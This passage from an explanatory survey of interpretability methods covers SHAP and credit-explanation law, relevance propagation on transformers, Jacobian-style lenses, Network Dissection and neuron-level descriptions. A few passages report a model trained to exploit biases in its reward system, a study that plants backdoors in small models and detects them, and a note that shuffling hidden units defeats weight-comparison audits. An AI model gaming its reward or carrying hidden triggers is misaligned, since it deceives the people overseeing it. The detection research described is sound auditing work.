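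The methods can disagree without any of them being broken, because they measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks, and trains models so that the explanation methods agree more. More agreement would make the explanations easier to use, but the methods could agree and still all be wrong.

Correlated features make some instability unavoidable. If income and postcode carry the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. If the bank retrains its model and the new version relies on the other feature, a faithful ranking has to change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation.

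LIME and SHAP are still in use partly because they are convenient. SHAP gives one number per feature, the numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and TreeSHAP is fast on the tree-based models that are common for tabular data. Krishna's interviewees used such explanations with customers and managers, who want a short list of reasons. Kumar and colleagues describe the risk in this, citing fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. An explanation can seem plausible even when the model relies on something else.

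Model review is a more defensible use. If a patient's ID number has a high score, something has probably gone wrong with the data, and a reviewer can check by removing the column and retraining. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve asked banks to check that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. SHAP can help assess conceptual soundness, but it can't replace monitoring or the comparison with outcomes.

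### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to say how to get them. The official commentary says the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. A lender that uses a scoring system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

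This is close to what SHAP does. For a linear scorecard with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives each feature a score of

φ_i = w_i (x_i − mean of x_i)

which is the first comparison exactly. The second comparison corresponds to a different choice of background data. In the loan example, a lender using the first would name both low income and missed payments, while a lender using the second would name only low income. The commentary permits either, so the law doesn't settle the choice that the mathematics left open. It does count against the version of SHAP that gave postcode a score of −12, since the model never used postcode.

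European law requires something different. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled, under EU data protection law, to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court said a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. SHAP scores don't provide this information, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed, but running the model again with different data does.

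Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP ranking might help describe the model's role, but it can't show how much attention a loan officer paid to the score, which could matter more.

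### Language models

Both tools can treat the words of a prompt as features, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Even if a long prompt is grouped into 20 passages, one exact explanation requires running 2²⁰, or about a million, subsets. Faster calculations rely on sampling, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews many ways of doing it. Deleting words also produces text unlike the model's training data, which is the same problem as the impossible applicants. Attribution over whole passages still seems useful for questions such as which of several documents an answer depended on, because removing a document leaves a normal prompt.

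Interpretability teams at AI companies have made little use of either tool, probably because they wanted to know how a network computes its answers, and LIME and KernelSHAP are designed to use only its inputs and outputs. A team that can run and modify its own model also has less need for a summary of what would happen if parts of the input were missing, because it can directly test the cases it cares about.

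## How does layer-wise relevance propagation work, and why is it used on transformers now?

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes a network's output score back through its layers, dividing it along the way until each input has a share. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the network's internals, but it takes only one backward pass. Bach and colleagues introduced it in Berlin in 2015 to explain image classifiers, and for years it competed with other methods for making saliency maps. Researchers now use it on transformers largely because its rules can be implemented as small changes to the gradient calculation. Those changes have helped researchers study a language model's internals as well as its input.

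### Dividing the score

If unit i has activation a_i and feeds unit j through a weight w_ij, it contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij to unit j's sum. The basic rule divides the relevance R_j of each unit in proportion to these contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, where z_j = Σ_k z_kj

The shares of R_j add up to R_j, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues called this conservation. (If a unit also adds a constant to its sum, the constant takes a share that never reaches the inputs.)

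Take a network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two hidden units with rectifiers, and one output:

A = 2x₁ − x₂ = 3
B = x₁ + 2x₂ = 4
output = A + 2B = 11

A contributed 3 to the output and B contributed 8, so those are their relevances. Within A, x₁ contributed 4 and x₂ contributed −1, so x₁ gets 4/3 of A's relevance, which is 4, and x₂ gets −1. Within B, each input contributed 2, so each gets half of B's relevance, which is 4. In total, x₁ has 8 and x₂ has 3, which add up to 11.

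The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 100 and −99, its sum is 1, and a single point of relevance turns into shares of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 1, those shares shrink to 50 and −49.5. Some relevance disappears at each step, mostly from units whose inputs cancel. Another of the Berlin rules ignores negative contributions altogether. The choice of rule changes the answer even in the small network above:

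| Rule for the step from hidden units to inputs | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 6.2 | 2.45 | 8.65 |
| Positive contributions only | 7 | 4 | 11 |

### The horses and the photographer's tag

The method became widely known through a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright notice. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a model trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The model used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local patterns in an image, and recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's copyright notice in a lower corner, and on these the LRP maps placed much of the relevance on the notice.

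Looking through thousands of maps for such cases is slow, so the researchers automated part of the search. Their procedure, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones most like it, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few to the outside.
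4. Have a person look at examples from each group.

For horses, the groups corresponded to different strategies. In some photographs the relevance was on the horse and rider, in others on the hurdles of a showjumping course, and in others on the tag. When the researchers edited out the tag, the model no longer detected the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the model detected a horse.

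The edits make the case much stronger than a heat map alone would. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later documented that people rarely find a flaw on a map unless they already suspect it. Clustering helps with this problem because a reviewer who sees dozens of maps with the same bright corner can notice the flaw without suspecting it beforehand. However, the tag was easy to recognise because it always appeared in about the same place. Clustering shrunken maps would be less likely to isolate a flaw that moves around or covers the whole image.

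### Objections to the rules

Ancona and colleagues showed that the epsilon rule is a gradient calculation that replaces the slope of each unit's activation function with the unit's output divided by its input. For a rectifier, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so with ε close to zero, the rule reduces to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are rectifiers. In the example above, the gradients are 4 and 3, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 8 and 3 again. Gradient times input is simpler and, in such networks, has the same conservation property and the same weaknesses, so conservation is a weak reason to trust the basic rule.

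The rules that favour positive contributions do give different maps, but they have a worse problem. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that these maps can become almost independent of the later layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. After three layers, relevance that started entirely on the first unit is split 50.4% to 49.6%, and relevance that started entirely on the second is split 49.6% to 50.4%. The choice of class determines where the relevance starts, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" end up nearly identical. Negative shares can prevent this, because they allow differences to survive or grow.

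The Berlin group responded mainly by using different rules in different layers. An overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) recommended the basic rule near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle, and a gamma rule near the input. The gamma rule strengthens positive weights without discarding negative ones. With this combination, the upper layers still separate the classes, and the lower ones give a cleaner picture. This deals with much of the problem that Sixt and colleagues found, but it gives the user more choices to make.

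Whether those choices are arbitrary is harder to settle. The group had derived many of its rules from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that approximates each layer with a linear function around a reference point. Sixt and Landgraf argued in 2022 that the theory either reduces to gradient times input or, if the reference points may vary with the input, can justify any explanation. A better defence of the rules is that several versions of LRP did well in the blurring tests by Binder and colleagues. Such tests can support a particular combination of rules on a particular kind of network, but researchers have to repeat them when the architecture changes.

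### Why transformers needed new rules

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early use on a transformer, adapted the original rules to score whole attention heads in a translation model. The original rules assume that each unit adds up contributions and then applies a simple function. But a transformer also multiplies activations together and rescales whole vectors, and those operations break the conservation of relevance.

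Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a vector and divides by its standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Suppose the output is five times the first of these numbers, which is 5. Changing 3 to 3.1 doesn't change the output, because the division cancels the increase, so both gradients are zero and the inputs receive none of the 5 points of relevance. In longer vectors the individual relevance scores are usually not zero, but their sum is still close to zero.

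Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, fixed this by treating the standard deviation as a constant on the backward pass. The output in the example is then 2.5 · (x₁ − x₂), so the inputs get relevances of 7.5 and −2.5, which add up to 5.

In attention, gradient times input counts relevance twice. A head multiplies a value by an attention weight, which also depends on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the result is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to the value and another 2 to the weight. Ali and colleagues treated the weight as a constant, so the value receives all the relevance and the total stays at 2. However, no relevance then reaches the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weight.

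Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, gave the value and the weight one point each and then sent the weight's share back through the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights:

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

Here x_i is a raw score, s_i is the resulting weight, and R′_i is the relevance arriving at that weight. The formula comes from a linear approximation of the softmax at the current input. The approximation's constant term absorbs part of the relevance, so the relevance assigned to the raw scores may not add up to the total that arrived at the weights.

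A rival approach by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) used LRP only as one step. For each attention layer, they multiplied the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients, kept the positive results, averaged over the heads, and added the identity matrix to represent information that stays at the same position. They then multiplied the resulting matrices across all layers, a procedure called rollout, to get one score per token or image patch. The method worked better than plain attention maps in their tests, but it can't show evidence against an answer or identify which MLP neuron was involved. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) kept the rollout and restricted it to attention heads identified as important.

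As of 2024, AttnLRP had the best results in its developers' own tests, which removed inputs to a vision transformer and the language model LLaMA 2 in order of relevance. On images, the older rules of Ali and colleagues did nearly as well when combined with the gamma rule. Much of AttnLRP's gain on images therefore seems to have come from how it handles linear layers rather than from its new softmax formula.

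Later work has questioned that formula. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared relevance with the effect of removing each token, and found closer agreement when relevance did not pass through the softmax. It also objected to splitting relevance equally between multiplied terms, because the result depends on how the terms are grouped. Computing (a · b) · c gives half the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b, while computing a · (b · c) gives half to a, although the output is the same. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argued that all these methods neglect the relevance belonging to a token's position in the text.

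Researchers have made more progress on making the rules convenient to use. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP only inside attention blocks and left out the MLP activations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) uses the record of operations that software already keeps for calculating gradients, so the method doesn't have to be rewritten for each architecture. The efficient version of LRP, which most people now use, multiplies the input by a modified gradient, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains.

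### Relevance patching

Once LRP was a modified gradient, researchers could put it wherever they had been using an ordinary one. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, measures how much a component matters, but it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

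where a is a component's activation and L is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two words' scores. The estimate can be poor when a patch changes the activation a lot.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in this formula with LRP's coefficient. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, had originally proposed attribution patching.

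SiLU, an activation function used in many language models, shows why the replacement can help. It multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1. At z = 2, the output is 1.76 and the gradient is 1.09. If a patch sets z to zero, the output drops by 1.76, but the gradient predicts a drop of 2.18. LRP's rule treats σ(2) = 0.88 as a constant, so it predicts the correct drop of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. The rule isn't exact for patches that set z to other values, and errors in other layers can still add up.

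Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to", which the model should continue with "John". They used 100 pairs of prompts and eight models, and measured how closely the estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching matched the results of activation patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching also improved the estimates greatly for the residual stream, but less for attention outputs, where the rules are most disputed.

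This is stronger evidence than there was for LRP's heat maps, because activation patching provides measured effects to compare with. Those effects come from short template sentences and models of up to seven billion parameters, so long free-form answers remain untested. In a separate test, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, using one backward pass instead of ten steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues developed the method independently and, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), used it to trace circuits through individual neurons. They found it was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

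### The Jacobian lens and its successors

Anthropic's interpretability team came to the same rules through a different problem, which was reading the concepts a model is using in its middle layers. The older logit lens applies the model's output step directly to a middle-layer vector, as if the remaining layers changed nothing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first translate the vector into the form it would have at the end. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the matrix

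J_l = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Each entry says how much one number in the final vector changes, on average, when one number in the middle vector changes slightly. They average over positions and 1,000 prompts, to separate what a direction generally makes the model say from its effect in one context. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by J_l and applying the output step then gives a ranked list of words.

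These lists often contain words from neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. In a model trained to exploit biases in its reward system, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". Removing the directions for such words from the activations changed the model's behaviour, so the model uses the information these words describe.

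They interpret these representations as a workspace that many parts of the model read from and write to. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant whether or not the workspace analogy holds. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a more modest mathematical account, in which the lens predicts a few concepts the model is likely to express soon.

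The J-lens lists only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and that fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the test scored the rank of the correct answer, so the result is better evidence about small models and next-word prediction than about unspoken concepts in large models.

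The noise in early layers could mean that there was nothing to find there, or that errors built up as the gradient passed back through dozens of layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tested the second explanation by computing the same average with three LRP rules in the backward pass. The R-lens treats the scale in the normalisation layers and the σ(z) factor in SiLU as constants, and halves the relevance at multiplicative gates in the MLP layers. It applies no rule to attention, so it avoids the disputed softmax rule. The model's calculations are unchanged, as the *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* release points out, so any difference between the two lenses comes from the backward pass.

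For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't list it until layer 14. Across tests with multi-step questions, foreign-language prompts, misspellings and rhymes, the R-lens found the expected word more often in every model except the smallest of each type, and its advantage grew with model size. The J-lens also found most of the concepts that the R-lens found early, but at later layers, so the R-lens mainly makes it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer.

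A cleaner list can still be less accurate, as guided backpropagation's sharp pictures showed. The R-lens's developers therefore tested it on 30 multi-step questions by removing the direction for the intermediate word from the model's activations. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. This is good evidence that the early-layer words are real, although 30 questions is a small sample.

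In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, adopted the R-lens's backward pass in Anthropic's own J++ lens. Their main change was to the averaging. Some positions in a text give very noisy gradients, so they sort each layer's activations into clusters, compute a separate matrix for each cluster, and combine the matrices with learned weights:

J++_l = Σ_i w_i · J_(l, i)

The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Unlike those two, it needs labelled examples to set the weights. For example, on a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". The weights are therefore chosen partly for success on similar questions.

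An outside study, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), applied the lens to a task further from its training. The researchers planted backdoors in copies of a small open model, so that a hidden trigger would switch on some unwanted behaviour. They compared the weights before and after, extracted the main directions of change, and used lenses to turn these into words. With the J++ lens, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. It ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12 settings, and higher than with the J-lens in 11. The study did not test the R-lens, so it can't separate the benefit of relevance propagation from that of the clustering. An attacker can also defeat the weight comparison by shuffling the order of the model's hidden units, whichever lens the auditor uses.

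## Can a single neuron be matched to a concept?

The Jacobian lens turns a whole layer's activations into words. An older method, Network Dissection, tries to name each unit separately. Bau and colleagues designed it for image classifiers, where a unit is one convolutional filter and its activations form a map of the photograph. Network Dissection chooses each unit's name automatically and scores the match, so nobody has to name the unit by looking at its synthesised image or the photographs that activate it most.

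### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

The method needs a large set of images in which people have already marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to exact pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, the procedure is:

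1. Run the network on every image and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labels and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

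where M is the set of pixels the unit marks in an image, L is the set labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the dataset. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector.

Suppose the dataset has 100,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are labelled "dog". The unit marks 500 pixels (0.5%), and 300 of them are on dogs. The two sets together cover 500 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,200 = 0.14. A unit that marked only dog pixels could still score only 500/2,000 = 0.25, because the threshold limits it to 500 pixels. Bau and colleagues published examples from one layer of a ResNet classifier with IoUs from 0.087 to 0.293.

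The cut-off of 0.04 is still lenient. The unit in this example would pass with only 97 of its 500 pixels on dogs. That is far more than the 10 expected by chance, but four-fifths of the unit's pixels would be on something else. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The score is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for establishing that one unit means "dog".

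Network Dissection also used crowdworkers to check its labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people could agree on a description for 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted the method's labels for 71% of those units, while a second group of raters accepted the human descriptions for 91%. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels, partly because the Broden dataset has few labels for simple patterns, and the method can't give a unit a good label if the dataset lacks what the unit responds to.

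### Are the units special?

Earlier researchers had reported that a random mixture of units was as easy to interpret as a single unit. If so, we could learn little from a unit's label about how the network organises its information. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units and loses no information. With two units, one for dogs and one for cars, a 45-degree rotation gives

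u₁ = (dog + car)/√2
u₂ = (car − dog)/√2

After the rotation, each unit depends on both dogs and cars. If Q is the rotation and f(x) the original activations, the rest of the network can recover f(x) by applying the reverse rotation to Qf(x), so the rotated network classifies every image exactly as before.

After a random rotation of all 256 units, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated network contained the same information and performed equally well, so this is good evidence that training had aligned concepts with individual units.

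The experiment compares units only with random directions, so another set of directions could be even better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) accounted for more of the network's function than neurons did and were easier for people to understand.

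### Switching units off and on

A unit's activation can overlap with trees in thousands of photographs without the network using that unit to recognise anything. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) therefore set chosen units to zero and measured what the network could no longer do. Their classifier, a VGG-16, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They had replaced the human labels with a segmentation program that could mark 1,825 concepts in any image.

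They first ranked the last convolutional layer's 512 units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. The top four were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows how accurately the network told ski resorts from other scenes after units were removed, where guessing would give 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
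| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units barely affected accuracy over all 365 classes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. Experiments on the other classes gave similar results. They show that the network depends on a few units for each class, but they are weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct. A unit labelled "snow" might respond to any bright, smooth surface, and removing it would still make the network worse at recognising ski resorts.

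Image generators allow a better test of the labels, because a change in a unit produces a visible change in the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic images. For a set of units and a concept such as "tree", they measured

effect = (average tree area with the units forced on) − (average tree area with the units forced off)

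In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took a network that generated pictures of churches and switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed and the parts of them that trees had hidden became visible. Switching on 20 door units added doors of a suitable size and style to buildings, but almost never to the sky or a tree. Because the researchers had chosen the units by their labels, these results directly support the labels.

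The labels did not identify every unit that mattered, though. Nearly half of the tree area remained, and a kitchen generator could draw windows without activating its best-known window unit. Bau and colleagues had also found in 2018 that they could remove more trees if they chose units by measured effect instead of IoU.

### From labels to descriptions

A single word is often too crude a label for a neuron. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed logical combinations of concepts, such as "water AND NOT blue". There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used a beam search. It starts with single concepts, extends the ten best with AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results by IoU, and repeats up to a fixed length. This can miss the best formula if its parts score badly on their own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025)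 gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to find it.

The best formula always scores at least as high as the best single concept, because a single concept also counts as a formula. A formula like "dog OR wheel" may describe the unit accurately while showing that the unit doesn't stand for one concept. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the method still needs images with labelled regions.

Two methods from 2022 avoided fixed lists of labelled regions. MILAN, from Hernandez and colleagues at MIT, trained a captioning model on people's descriptions of the image regions that activated various units. For a new unit with top regions E, it looks for a description d with a high value of

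log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The second term penalises phrases that would fit almost any unit. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It scores each candidate word against a large set of images, then picks the word whose scores rise and fall most like the unit's activations.

In 2023 OpenAI applied the idea to text in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 read passages marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A separate run of GPT-4 received only the description and new passages, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

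Suppose a neuron responds to both Paris and cricket, and its activations on six tokens are (8, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0), where the first token is "Paris" and the third is "wicket". The simulator, given the description "Paris", predicts (10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The correlation is 0.76, although the description leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. The score depends on the choice of test passages as much as on the formula, since the same description could score a perfect 1 on passages that don't mention cricket.

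Transluce, a non-profit research lab, built on this in 2024 with a model fine-tuned for the simulation step. As Arora and colleagues describe, Transluce generated 20 descriptions for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one from which the simulator best predicted the real activations. Choosing descriptions this way makes them better predictors of when a neuron fires, but it doesn't test how the neuron affects the model's output.

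### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

The first results on language models were discouraging. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project, recalls that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to more than one concept, like the unit in an image model that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

A neuron's description could also depend on the dataset used to produce it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences from each of several datasets that most activated a neuron. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another had a different one. A researcher who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the theme they found.

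The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in small networks. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, but three concepts can fit if they point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier sets the negative values to zero and recovers A exactly. Concepts interfere when several are active at once, so the scheme works best when each is rare. With hundreds of dimensions, a network can fit far more directions than it has neurons, all nearly perpendicular to one another. A single neuron then helps represent many concepts, which would make it polysemantic.

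But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In the rotation example above, both new units respond to dogs and cars because the concepts aren't aligned with the units, even though two units are enough to represent two concepts without overlap.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. In the small one-layer model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find better units. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

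x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction in a learned dictionary, and f_i says how active that feature is. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than x has numbers. Training rewards the SAE both for reproducing x accurately and for using only a few features at a time. The features looked much cleaner than neurons, and SAEs soon became one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability.

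SAEs also have drawbacks. They never reconstruct the model's activations exactly, so part of the model's computation is left in an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues note that one concept may also split into several features, or a specific feature may absorb cases that belong to a more general one.

SAEs also did badly on a null-model test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained transformers. As with probes, a random network's activations still reveal which words were in the text, so an SAE can find a feature for "Paris" or for a comma, and a describer can easily predict when it will be active. A high description score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects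 something the model learned, though SAEs may still find such features in trained models.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Arora and colleagues, in a paper from January 2026, compared neurons with SAE features on a practical task, which was finding the smallest circuit that controls a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and computed

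faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is the preference for the right verb and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, and nothing by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also fixed the circuit itself at its average to check that the preference disappeared.

Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP layer's output, after the layer projects its neuron activations down to the size of the residual stream. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and around 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Results on two Gemma models supported this conclusion.

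This is strong evidence that small circuits can be found without the SAE's extra dictionary, at least for grammar in short template sentences, but it doesn't show that people can understand the neurons. In a second experiment, on questions about state capitals, an automatic search found 257 important neurons for one question, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. One of these, which Transluce's description linked to the word "is" before a state capital, behaved as expected. Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

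Cammarata went much further in October. The retrained InceptionV1 had a newer architecture but the same data and size as the original. In its last layer, 99–100% of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds. If a shortage of neurons had been forcing unrelated concepts together, the smaller networks should have mixed them more.

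For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the odd combinations seem to have developed from a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

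The retraining result is hard to explain if superposition caused the mess in InceptionV1. The 90% figure is less secure because it depends on how weak an activation the auditor still checks and on what the auditor counts as related. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

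They then traced which neurons cause a given neuron to fire and which ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model with the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
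- Activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.
- Agents could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first of these tests is fairly easy to pass, because a random passage will rarely be about anything near the neuron's subject. A description as broad as "religion" could pass even if the neuron responded only to the Gospels. The repair test is much more demanding, because the predictions have to work inside the model. A random network would also have trouble passing it, because switching off one of its neurons does no meaningful damage to repair.

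Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, and they used the Jacobian lens to turn that vector into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on passages about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Transluce's description, which covers only when the neuron fires, doesn't include the name.

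In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses the concern that each layer encodes concepts differently. However, the method has the same limits as the lens and may miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen without training generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

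### What counts as one concept?

The studies sound as though they measured the same thing, but they didn't.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
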